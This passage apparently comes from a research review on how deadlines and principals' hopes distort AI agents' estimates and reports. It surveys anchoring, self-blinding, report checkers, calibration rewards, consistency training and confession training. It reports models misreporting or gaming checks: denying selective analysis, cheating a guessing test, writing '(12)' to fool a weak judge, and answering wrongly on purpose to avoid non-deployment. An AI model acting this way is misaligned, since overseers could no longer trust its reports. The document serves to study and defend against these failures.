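| Wrong labels corrected | 21.6% | 23.0% | 11.3% |

In the writing task, describing the text as a revision accounts for 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop. The other 0.44 can't be attributed to the score alone, because the full history also added the attempt number and changed the layout. For the messages, the revision wording made little difference, but the full history halved the number of corrections. In a separate set of messages, GPT-4.1 labelled 167 correctly without history. With the history, it changed 17 of those to a wrong label that the history contained.

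On the writing task, GPT-4.1's response was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of a failing grade mattered more than its size, whereas anchoring would pull the rating towards the earlier score. On a summarisation task, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's rating by about 0.27.

### Does the written reasoning admit the influence?

Paired prompts can also test whether an agent discloses that the principal's expectation influenced its answer. An evaluator finds the answers that changed when the prompt included the expectation, then counts how many of their explanations mention it. Answers that didn't change should not count as failures to disclose, because the expectation may not have affected them. Some answers would also have changed after neutral rewording, so the count needs a baseline, as in any other paired test.

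A model can give a technical reason for a verdict that the context seems to have caused. Shahriar and colleagues examined nine vulnerable pieces of code that GPT 5.2 flagged when the prompt named a principal security engineer as the author, but considered safe under a neutral prompt or when the author was a junior developer. GPT 5.2 identified the actual vulnerability in two cases, was partly right in another two, and was clearly wrong in the other five. In one of those five, it reported a memory problem that did not exist, and its explanation didn't mention the author. But explanations were limited to ten words, which left little room to say that the author's role had affected the verdict, and a short explanation is not a full record of the model's reasoning.

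Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes select strongly for favourable results while claiming that they don't. They detected this by replaying the agent on subsamples of the data, which doesn't require an honest explanation. Their measure is

λ = (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks favourable) / (how often it chooses the analysis overall)

If an agent chooses an analysis on 60 percent of the favourable subsamples and 30 percent of all subsamples, the ratio of the two rates, λ, is 2. Under the null hypothesis, a p-value of 0.03 or less should occur 3 percent of the time, but by Bayes' rule it occurs 6 percent of the time among the analyses this agent selects, so the corrected p-value is 0.06.

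In one application, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a different dataset, kept to the same analysis throughout. An agent can make a false denial without lying, because choosing a method after looking at the data can favour significant results even if the agent isn't looking for them. An agent's statement that a principal's hopes did not affect its assessment is therefore weak evidence, but an admission that they did gives the reader a specific reason to check the assessment.

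### An agent judging the risk of its own work

The code reviewers, triage service and judges all assessed something they had not made. The data analysts reported on their own analyses, but they were assessing whether a hypothesis was true, not whether their own actions might do harm. None of these experiments shows whether an agent judges its own work too leniently when it assesses risk.

The finding that close decisions are easier to sway probably carries over best to risk assessments. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, an earlier verdict changed detection by an average of 17 points for vulnerabilities that required reasoning about the program and 10 points for those with a recognisable pattern. The risk of a migration is usually a matter of judgement too, at least until the agent has rehearsed the migration. A failed rehearsal would be strong evidence against the principal's optimism, and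 models tend to weigh tool results heavily.

But the agent may be told "this should be low risk" before it decides what to test. If that expectation leads the agent to skip the rehearsal, it will not see the evidence that might have corrected the expectation. The security and triage experiments could not measure this effect because every version of a prompt contained the same code or symptoms, so they may understate how much expectations affect an agent that gathers its own evidence.

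The principal's wording is likely to matter too. "I expect this to be low risk" resembles the stated belief that left Claude Code's and Codex's verdicts unchanged, whereas "show that this is low risk" resembles the instruction that reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts. A verdict of "low", "medium" or "high" also gives an agent more freedom than a probability with a fixed rule for interpreting it.

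The results for judges are most relevant to long jobs. An agent that resumes a migration from notes marked "low risk" is in a similar position to GPT-4.1 with the earlier label in its prompt. The effect may differ in size, because GPT-4.1 is an old model and the labels concerned messages rather than risk. The danger is greater when the notes are the agent's own, because the agent can write down the principal's optimistic remark in the first session and read it in the next as its own finding, with no sign of where it came from.

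## Which ways of asking give reports that the deadline does not move?

A deadline can't influence an estimate if the estimator never sees the deadline. Methods for protecting estimates differ mainly in how close they come to this. They range from telling the agent to ignore the deadline to getting the estimate from a separate session that has no access to the deadline. Researchers have mostly tested these methods against the influence of irrelevant numbers, earlier scores and users' opinions, so applying the results to deadlines takes some inference.

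### Telling the model to ignore it

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou (2024) tested this instruction on 12 forecasting questions, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on a Sunday afternoon. Each prompt gave a relevant fact, such as the previous Sunday's temperature, and somebody's prediction, either low (60°F in the Ottawa example) or high (76°F).

In Lou's figures, GPT-4o's anchoring index averaged 0.78 over the 12 questions with the ordinary prompt, 0.88 when the prompt told the model to ignore the prediction, and 0.89 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's average was 0.88 or 0.89 with all three prompts. Asking the models to state general principles first or to reflect on their answers didn't solve the anchoring problem either.

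A prediction from someone who may know more deserves some weight, so the original 0.78 isn't all distortion. But any effect that remains after an instruction to ignore the prediction is a failure to follow that instruction. The instruction's wording may have contributed, because it described the prediction as an expert's answer. "Ignore the 5 pm deadline set by the head of operations" could have the same weakness.

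Lou also showed GPT-4 the low and high predictions together. This worked on the eight questions where the model's unanchored answer lay between them. On the other four, GPT-4 stayed far off, for example answering 10 instead of 6. An invented second deadline would therefore help only if the person who adds it already knew roughly how long the work takes.

A warning to ignore a number can remove one of its effects and leave another. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, GPT-4.1 graded a summary with and without a note saying the summary was a revision and giving an earlier score. The note lowered the grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard it, and by 0.63 when the model had to analyse each criterion first. The warning did stop the grade from rising and falling with the earlier score. An agent told to ignore a deadline might likewise stop shifting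 its estimates towards a stated "four hours" but still respond to someone being in a hurry.

The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted messages into categories. Seeing a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent, but with the warning its accuracy was 74 percent whether or not it saw the label. Because the warning's effect differs between tasks, it is worth testing on the task where it will be used.

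A more elaborate instruction asks the model to answer as if it didn't know the biasing fact. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They compared each answer with the same model's answer when the prompt left out the person's race and gender. The table gives the average distance between the two answers in logits, the scores that determine the odds of "yes" against "no".

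| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a rewritten version that omits them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even where it reduced the average difference between groups. In the last row, the prompt contained the original as well as the rewritten version. Telling an agent to "estimate the work as if there were no deadline" might likewise produce a number that matches neither its estimate with the deadline nor the one it would have given without the deadline.

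### Newer models and longer reasoning

In November 2026, Jhang tested more recent models with an instruction to ignore a known outcome. The models first predicted how likely various outcomes of everyday situations were. In separate sessions, Jhang told them which outcome had happened and asked what they would have predicted beforehand. The instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers by 3.9 percentage points, and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher reasoning setting by 0.9.

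Newer models therefore respond to the instruction, but they may overcorrect. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at both reasoning settings gave outcomes they knew had happened a lower probability than they had given in advance. For Gemini, the gap was about 2 points at the lower setting and 4 at the higher one. An agent that overcorrected for a tight deadline would report more remaining work than it expected.

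Longer reasoning is no more dependable. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) allowed Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning about 30 management scenarios, five of which contained an anchor. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the models' biases, and anchoring persisted. However, Haiku used at most 620 tokens on average and GPT-5.1 used about 118 regardless of its allowance, so the test covered a narrower range of reasoning lengths than the allowances suggest.

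Kraishan had more success with adding a line that told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five scenarios. With so few scenarios, the improvement could still be chance (p = 0.057), but the line takes little effort to try.

Takenami and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning in price negotiations. Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, were less influenced by a seller's opening price when the prompt included a warning that the seller was using it as an anchor. The warning gave them a reason to distrust the price, which a bare instruction to ignore it would not do. A deadline is harder to dismiss because the agent still has to meet it.

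### Asking a copy that hasn't seen it

Unlike people, who can't forget a fact on request, a language model can put a question to a fresh copy of itself that never received the fact. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding. The model gets a tool that sends a prompt to a new session. It rewrites the original question without the biasing fact and sends it to the copy, which answers without access to the conversation. The model then reads the copy's answer and gives its own.

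The copy's answer can't depend on the fact if the rewritten question doesn't reveal it. On their own, the models often failed to use the tool or revealed the fact. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24 percent of cases and Qwen in 30 percent. GPT-4.1 never mentioned the person's race or gender outright, but its pronouns revealed the gender in a third of its calls to the copy. Qwen's pronouns revealed it in 78 percent of its calls.

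Christian and Mazor also tested giving each model the answer from a properly blinded copy of itself. Both models mostly adopted that answer. This brought their answers closer to the blinded ones than any other method did, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

A repeat of the test used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and changed only which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 and Qwen both strongly favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side. When each model was shown the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side the user was on, GPT-4.1 followed that verdict in 79 percent of cases and Qwen in 85 percent. This greatly reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

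GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent). Christian and Mazor take such differences as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But a model whose own answer already favoured the user would also disagree more often with a copy whose verdict didn't, and might overrule the copy because it gave more weight to its own answer. Under either explanation, the model that was given the fact is a poor choice to make the final judgment.

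It would be safer for the harness to remove the deadline from what a copy of the agent sees and send the copy's estimate straight to the principal. The agent could add its own estimate but couldn't replace the copy's without the principal knowing. Jørgensen similarly advises having one person clean up a specification before human estimators read it.

Self-blinding takes extra computation and waiting time. It takes more of both for an agent than for a model answering one question, because the copy also has to inspect the database or receive somebody's findings. Those findings can reveal the deadline, for instance in a note saying there is "no time for a rehearsal". Christian and Mazor used two older models and one-word answers, so it is not known how well an agent could blind a copy after hours of work.

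### Keeping urgency away from the planner

Jiang and Tang came closer to testing a deadline. They separated the part of the agent that makes decisions from the part that carries them out, and didn't show urgent messages or failed attempts to the decision-making part. The table shows the share of applicable rules that agents followed.

| Model | Ordinary agent, low pressure | Ordinary agent, high pressure | Isolated planner, low pressure | Isolated planner, high pressure |
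|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 68.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 70.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 40.1% | 35.4% |

Isolation helped Gemini most, raising its score under pressure by 9 points. GPT-4o gained less than 2 points. Qwen's decline under pressure shrank from 13 points to about 5, but mainly because the isolated version followed fewer rules under low pressure.

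Prompt-based remedies had mixed effects in the same experiment. Repeating the safety rules prominently brought Qwen to 40.9 percent under pressure, which was better than its score with isolation. But GPT-4o scored 51.1 percent with the repeated rules and 52.9 percent when it had to criticise its own plan first, both below its score without any remedy.

These figures measure what agents did, and Jiang and Tang did not test whether isolation makes reports more accurate. It could make them less accurate by hiding failed attempts, which are evidence of risk and remaining work. If a rollback rehearsal has failed twice, the agent should report more of both. The agent writing the report should therefore see the failures but not the urgent messages. The method also requires a harness with a separate planner, which many products don't have.

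### Ranges, "impossible" and several estimates

Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't stop an anchor from shifting the estimate. When people gave ranges after hearing a manager's guess, the ranges shifted along with their estimates, and the ranges in *BAGEN* usually missed the true figure even without a deadline. A range is still useful because the principal needs it to calculate the chance of finishing in time.

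An explicit "impossible" option gives the agent an honest way to decline, but agents don't always take it. In the number-guessing test, gpt-oss-120b could submit −1 to admit failure and still cheated in more than half of its runs. Asking for the probability of finishing on time also gives more information, because a job with a 10 percent chance is unlikely to finish on time but not impossible.

Jhang examined a format in which a model gives five estimates, each with a weight, and the final figure is their weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol put the probability of a statement at 2 percent when asked directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

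The format reduced the log anchoring index for random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b. A formal test on Sonnet 5.5 found no clear change.

Across all of Jhang's topics, 11 of the 45 planned tests found an effect in a consistent direction, and some of these concerned matters other than the format. Only one effect, a harmful one, clearly exceeded the size Jhang had set in advance as important. After learning that an outcome had happened, gpt-oss-120b should have given it a probability near 100 percent, but its answers fell 10.7 points further short with five estimates than with one. Sonnet's answers improved by 4.2 points.

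*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports more favourable results for the format. Asking for five weighted estimates produced fewer extreme probabilities in all three models tested, and reduced how far the answers moved in the expected direction by 2.5 to 13.7 points. However, two of the models' answers also moved in the opposite direction more often. Smaller movements are an improvement only if the answers had been moving too far, and a format that makes an agent respond less to an irrelevant deadline could also make it respond less to a failed test.

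In a follow-up, Jhang asked four models to solve probability problems with calculable answers. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for a single direct answer, 7.8 for several estimates and 10.5 for several estimates with weights. It was 0.8 when the prompt told the models to work through the arithmetic. Averaging the same weighted estimates differently changed the error by about 0.05 points, so most of the extra error came from asking for weights rather than using them.

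Step-by-step reasoning helped here but failed in Lou's test, probably because these problems can be solved by calculation, unlike predicting next Sunday's temperature. An agent can partly calculate how long a database migration will take, because it can measure the amount of data and the copying speed. Asking for that calculation is more promising than asking for more guesses.

### Questions, rewrites and checks on finished work

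Once work has begun, the principal can also ask about what the agent has already done. The agents that Xu and colleagues questioned directly answered 93.6 percent of the questions correctly without using any tools.

The difficulty is knowing what to ask. Xu and colleagues drew their questions from the complete record, which a busy principal hasn't read. The principal could use a fixed list of questions to cover the most likely omissions, such as which planned steps the agent skipped, which checks failed and what exactly each successful test covered. None of these studies tested such a list, and a pointed question may itself suggest that something went wrong.

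Having a model rewrite the reports at the same length gained only about eight points. Telling it to focus on the kinds of facts that reports usually omit produced no measurable further gain.

Longer additions helped readers recover more facts. Xu and colleagues looked separately at facts that readers couldn't infer from other information. Readers recovered 2 percent of these from the original reports, 3 percent with an ordinary summary, and 60 percent with a summary aimed at the usual omissions. The targeted summary was typically about 5,700 characters long. When they limited it to roughly 1,500, readers recovered 11 percent. A principal who asks for a brief report because time is short may therefore lose much of the information a targeted summary could provide.

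In 99 cases where a report had been too vague, adding evidence from the record raised scores by 19 points, while adding another mention of the relevant fact brought no improvement. The 19-point gain overstates the benefit, because the evidence was chosen using the correct answers.

A separate model can check the report against the agent's records. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build FaithDetector, which reads the report and the log of the preceding work, picks out checkable claims, and marks each one as faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. Its instructions cover common errors they found in real sessions, such as reporting a test of an old version as a test of the new one.

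Telling a model what to look for made it much better at finding unfaithful claims in reports. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector, which does this, found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. When the same model was simply asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims, it found only 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct.

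One of the cases behind these instructions was a database migration in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all needed the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before it reached the indexes. A checker has to notice that the tests never covered this condition, which is harder than confirming that they passed.

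FaithDetector can miss false claims, and it checks only what a report includes, not what it omits. It also can't use past records to verify a forecast such as "two hours left". Direct questions address the omissions, and the forecast can be compared with a blinded estimate.

### A procedure for the database migration

At the company that wants its database on a new server by 5 pm, somebody who won't estimate the work writes a version of the request without the deadline before the work is assigned. This version describes the whole job and the required standard, but leaves out words such as "urgent", the hope that the risk is low, and any earlier estimate by someone who knew the deadline.

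A fresh agent session inspects the database, measures the copying speed and lists the parts of the job. It expects two hours for the live tables, an hour and a half for the audit history, an hour for the rollback rehearsal, and an hour and a half for final checks. It estimates a 50 percent chance of finishing within the six-hour total and a 90 percent chance of finishing within nine hours. It puts the chance of losing data at 2 percent with the rehearsal and 6 percent without it. The harness saves these answers.

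At 1 pm, the company reveals that there are four hours. The harness can now calculate the chance of finishing from the saved figures, without asking a model. Suppose the duration T follows a log-normal distribution, which allows for long overruns. The standard deviation of its logarithm is

σ = ln(9/6) / 1.28 ≈ 0.32

where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a normal distribution and its 90 percent point. The chance of finishing in time is

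P(T ≤ 4) = Φ(ln(4/6) / 0.32) ≈ 10 percent

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

The agent that will do the work then sees the deadline and answers three questions separately: how much work the full job needs, how likely it is to finish by 5 pm, and what the company could cut. Suppose it now says that the full job needs four and a half hours. The company compares this with the saved estimate of six hours and asks what the agent has learned about the database since. If the agent's only reason for the change is the deadline, the estimate stays at six hours.

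A good answer to the last question would propose moving the audit history and its half-hour of checks to tomorrow. This would leave four hours of work and about an even chance of finishing by 5 pm. Dropping the rehearsal too would raise that chance to about 80 percent, if the relative uncertainty stays the same, but would triple the chance of losing data. The company can then weigh the deadline against the risk, because neither estimate has been adjusted to fit the other.

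At 3 pm, another fresh session reads the log and estimates the remaining work. The harness removes the deadline from the log but leaves the clock times, which the session needs to calculate how fast the work is going. When the agent finishes, the company asks its fixed questions and has a separate model compare the report with the log.

None of these studies tested the whole procedure, and the support for its parts varies.

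| Step | What researchers tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without the deadline | Christian and Mazor: blinded answers about people and disputes | That the method works for estimates of an agent's work |
| Calculation from measured parts | Jhang: probability problems | That it also improves estimates of time |
| Three separate answers | Nothing directly | That separate questions keep the deadline out of the estimate |
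| New estimate from the log | *BAGEN*: replayed logs, with frequent errors | That removing the deadline helps |
| Questions about finished work | Xu and colleagues: 93.6% correct | That a fixed list works, also under a deadline |
| Comparison with the log | Yang and colleagues: 87% of unfaithful claims found | That it works as well on hurried reports |

The first step needs the least evidence, because a deadline can't affect a session that has no access to it. But an estimate made without the deadline can still be badly wrong. In AgentTime, agents under no time pressure estimated their running time at several times its actual length. The company should compare the six hours with how long earlier migrations took, if it has records of them.

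### When the deadline is worth knowing

Hiding the deadline loses information if the person who chose it knows the job. Suppose an engineer who ran the last migration set the deadline at four hours because they expect the work to take that long. If the engineer's judgement is as reliable as the agent's and independent of it, the best combined estimate is halfway between the agent's six hours and the engineer's four on a logarithmic scale, at √(6 × 4), or about 4.9 hours. The uncertainty also shrinks, and the chance of finishing in four hours rises from 10 to about 18 percent.

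A deadline can also change how the agent should do the work. The company might pay for a second server so that the agent can copy two groups of tables at once, which would shorten the job itself. The deadline may also affect the risk. If the support staff leave at 5 pm, a failure at 4:55 could keep customers out until morning, and an estimator who doesn't know this will understate the harm.

These are all reasons to tell the agent the deadline, who chose it and why, after it gives its blinded estimate. The agent can then revise its estimate and explain the change, and the company keeps both estimates. For a job of a few minutes, the extra session may be more trouble than a wrong estimate, so it makes more sense to let the agent start.

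## Can training make reports hold up under pressure?

A company can hide a deadline from an estimator, but the agent doing the work usually has to know it. A developer could instead train the agent so that knowing the deadline doesn't distort its reports. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so whether this works depends on which reports get the highest reward.

Suppose an agent believes it will finish on time with probability q, and reports a probability r. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent finishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. If training subtracts this score from the reward, the agent's expected loss is

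q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the loss is smallest when r = q. The agent does best to report what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Now suppose the graders also like to hear that work is on schedule, and the reward includes a bonus of b × r. Leaving out the constant term, the expected reward is

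br − (r − q)²

which is highest at r = q + b/2, or at r = 1 if q + b/2 is more than 1. An agent that expects a migration to take 40 hours, give or take 8, has about an 11 percent chance of finishing within 30. With b at 0.4, its best report is 0.11 + 0.2, or 31 percent. The exaggeration costs the agent 0.04 in accuracy and earns it 0.08 in bonus.

A principal who knew the size of the bonus could subtract 20 points from a report of 31 percent to recover the agent's estimate of 11 percent. But a report of 100 percent could come from any estimate of 80 percent or more. The bonus may also vary with the prompt. If graders value good news more when a prompt sounds urgent, training will teach the agent to exaggerate more under tight deadlines, even if its own estimate stays the same.

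Few developers would add such a bonus on purpose, but a grader that can't always detect false claims has a similar effect. Suppose there is an 11 percent chance that the agent's work is complete, and the grader misses half of all false claims. Saying "done" earns 1 point if the claim is true or the grader misses the error. The claim is then worth 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.56 points on average, and an honest "not finished" has to earn more than that to be the better choice. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) mentions a related problem from the company's work on hallucinations, where some datasets rewarded a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

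### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this is not a proper scoring rule and predicts that it will produce overconfident models. Suppose a model has probability q of finishing on time, and it answers "yes, I'll finish on time" with probability r and "no" otherwise. Its expected reward is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r), which is a straight line in r, so the best value of r is always 0 or 1. A model that sees an 11 percent chance of finishing therefore maximizes its expected reward by always answering "no", as if it were certain.

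*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and states its confidence, c. With a equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = a − (c − a)²

The Brier score alone would not be enough, because a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. With the extra point for correctness, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p², so it scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

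Some other proper rules lack this safeguard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can favor deliberate failure. A model that has an even chance of being right and reports this honestly would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. An agent trained this way could score higher by deliberately failing a difficult migration and predicting the failure than by trying to complete it.

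*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it substantially and kept accuracy high. Calibration also improved on kinds of questions that the training had not covered. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) scores the confidence a model states in an answer it has already given, so the model can't change the answer to suit that confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence expressed during the model's reasoning. These methods score confidence in answers to questions, so they don't show how an agent forecasts its own work under a deadline or budget.

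Such training might also help a model ignore irrelevant numbers. Jev may be an example, since the sentences it gave a shoplifter barely changed with the roll of two dice. According to *Narrow Decision Models*, Jev's developer, TypeSafe, used what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but has not published the details. In an open imitation of the method, the model picks an answer to which it gave probability p, then receives a reward of 1 − p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score. Showing that such training made Jev ignore the dice would require comparing it with a similar model that didn't receive the training.

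In principle, a proper reward could also reduce a deadline's influence on forecasts. In the earlier example, the agent whose estimate moved halfway towards a random 30-hour deadline reported a 27 percent chance of finishing instead of 11 percent. It would lose (0.27 − 0.11)², or about 0.026 points, per forecast. This penalty would apply only if the training jobs had deadlines, and it is small compared with a full point for completing the task.

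Agents also have some control over whether their forecasts come true. An agent that has reported a 90 percent chance of finishing by 5 pm could leave out the audit history and claim success. Unless the grader checked the full job, training would reward agents for leaving out parts of it.

### Training a model to estimate its budget

Lin and colleagues trained models directly on budget estimates, using replayed logs as in their main tests. Most of this work used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and an easier version of the puzzle Sokoban with one box and a limit of 2,500 tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the model saw part of a log and the correct answer, which was either "impossible" or a range around the number of tokens still needed.

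Training raised the model's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Half of the 380 test cases were possible and half impossible, so random guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The low starting score suggests that the model often gave unusable answers or made a systematic error. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model could already judge feasibility and mainly needed to learn the right format.

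Ranges were harder to get right. Before training, 10.5 percent contained the true figure. After supervised fine-tuning, 26 to 53 percent did, for most of the range widths used in training. Adding reinforcement learning gave 47 percent, with midpoints typically 28 percent away from the true figure. One model had reached 47 percent without reinforcement learning, but its midpoints were typically 49 percent off, so reinforcement learning may have improved the midpoints more than the share of ranges containing the true figure.

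Wider training ranges can raise the 47 percent. When the training ranges extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure, more than 90 percent of the model's ranges contained it. But a range that wide is almost useless when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens.

In the main tests, a narrow range could score up to 1 if it contained the true figure. During reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues multiplied a range's score by 1.8, gave 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible", and gave nothing for wrong answers. They chose these weights to stop the model from calling every task impossible.

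The weights also favour optimistic answers. If q is the chance of success, a model that could predict the exact cost would get an average reward of 1.8q for giving a figure and 0.2(1 − q) for answering "impossible", so it would do better to give the figure whenever q was above 10 percent. If the model gave ranges that contained the true figure 47 percent of the time and scored 0.75 when they did, the threshold would be about 24 percent. A model could therefore maximise its reward by reporting that a task was feasible when the model would probably fail at it.

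Without supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning failed completely, with models answering "impossible" to everything or giving answers in an invalid format. Even with both stages, results varied greatly between tasks and models.

| Task and model | Correct on feasibility | Ranges containing the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse costs, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Search-R1, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2% | 56.7% |
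| Sokoban, Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 0.0% |

SWE-bench, which uses real software problems, is the closest of these to an ordinary coding agent's work. It also had the worst results, and only 53 percent of the answers were in a valid format.

The skill also transferred poorly. On a task they weren't trained for, models earned 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on their training task. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on Search-R1, never gave a range in Sokoban that contained the true figure. The difficulty of the new task may explain some of the drop, but Lin and colleagues conclude that the answer format carries over while budget estimation is largely task-specific. Training an agent on database migrations might therefore do little to improve its estimates for other work.

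Lin and colleagues stated a budget in the prompts but did not vary it to see whether the estimates changed. Training a model only with a limit of 2,500 tokens does little to teach it to keep its estimate independent of the limit.

### Teaching the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training targets that independence directly. In the version that *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) calls bias-augmented consistency training, the developer first gives the model a clean prompt and saves its answer. The developer then adds a biasing cue to the prompt and trains the model to produce the same answer. The training reduces

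loss = −Σ log π(y | x)

where y is the saved answer, x is a prompt containing a cue, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in response to x. If the model's clean estimate is "six hours" and it gives that answer only 20 percent of the time after seeing a 5 pm deadline, the loss for that prompt is 1.61. At 80 percent, the loss is 0.22.

Another version, activation consistency training, makes the model's internal values on the two prompts more alike. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two versions. Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but training on answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When training on answers, developers use answers the model has just given, so they don't need to write their own or rely on those from an outdated model.

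*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the comparison to four methods and five models. One of its measures is the increase in the probability that a model gives a particular answer when the prompt suggests it. If a model calls a migration "low risk" 30 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 70 percent of the time after its principal has called it that, the increase is 40 percentage points. Training that reduced the 70 percent to 50 percent would halve the effect.

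These experiments aimed to reduce sycophancy and jailbreaks, not the influence of deadlines or budgets. Applying the method to deadlines would take care, because the chance of finishing should still change with the deadline. An agent trained to repeat its whole report might give an 11 percent chance of finishing within 30 hours, then still give 11 percent when the deadline moved to 50 hours. The training should therefore cover only the agent's estimate of how much work a fixed scope requires.

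Training would also need examples in which the deadline is informative. An agent trained only on random deadlines might learn to ignore one set by an engineer who has run the same migration before. In those examples, the answer the agent gives without a deadline would be the wrong target, and the developer would have to work out how far the deadline should move the estimate.

The method also preserves any error in the clean answer. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its running time by a factor of about 7 when it had no deadline, and consistency training could teach it to repeat that overestimate under every deadline. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a finding by Africa and Mani that such training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

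Another danger is obfuscation, a term from the same paper's title. The saved answer comes from a prompt without a deadline, so its explanation never mentions one. A model trained to imitate that answer might stop mentioning the deadline even when the deadline still affects its estimate, which would make the influence harder to detect. Self-blinding avoids this because the copy of the model that makes the estimate isn't given the deadline.

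### A separate report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI has tested a method called confessions. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault in the confession.

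Suppose an agent skips the rollback rehearsal and still earns 1 point for its work because the grader doesn't notice. If an honest confession earns another 0.9 points on average and a denial earns another 0.5, the agent gets 1.9 points by confessing and 1.5 by denying it. If the agent lost the point for its work when it confessed, it would get only 0.9 by confessing and would score higher by lying.

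Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that training models to confess can work even if the judge is easy to fool. If a lie fools the judge half the time, honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. A model that has cheated can show the judge how, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. But when the model says nothing went wrong, the judge loses this advantage and has to search the work for faults.

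OpenAI tested the idea by using the same weak model to judge both a model's work and its confessions of failure. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the letters, but the model's confessions to those failures became nearly 100 percent accurate.

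In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what proportion of violations went unreported. That proportion would be about 9 percent if the model had broken its instructions half the time, and 22 percent if it had broken them a fifth of the time.

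Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed to meet an objective instead of saying it was unsure. Confessions about good behaviour changed little because most were already accurate.

Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 percent, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that score. The trained model often admitted that the answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them. An agent might similarly admit that it skipped a rehearsal but not mention that it did so to meet a deadline.

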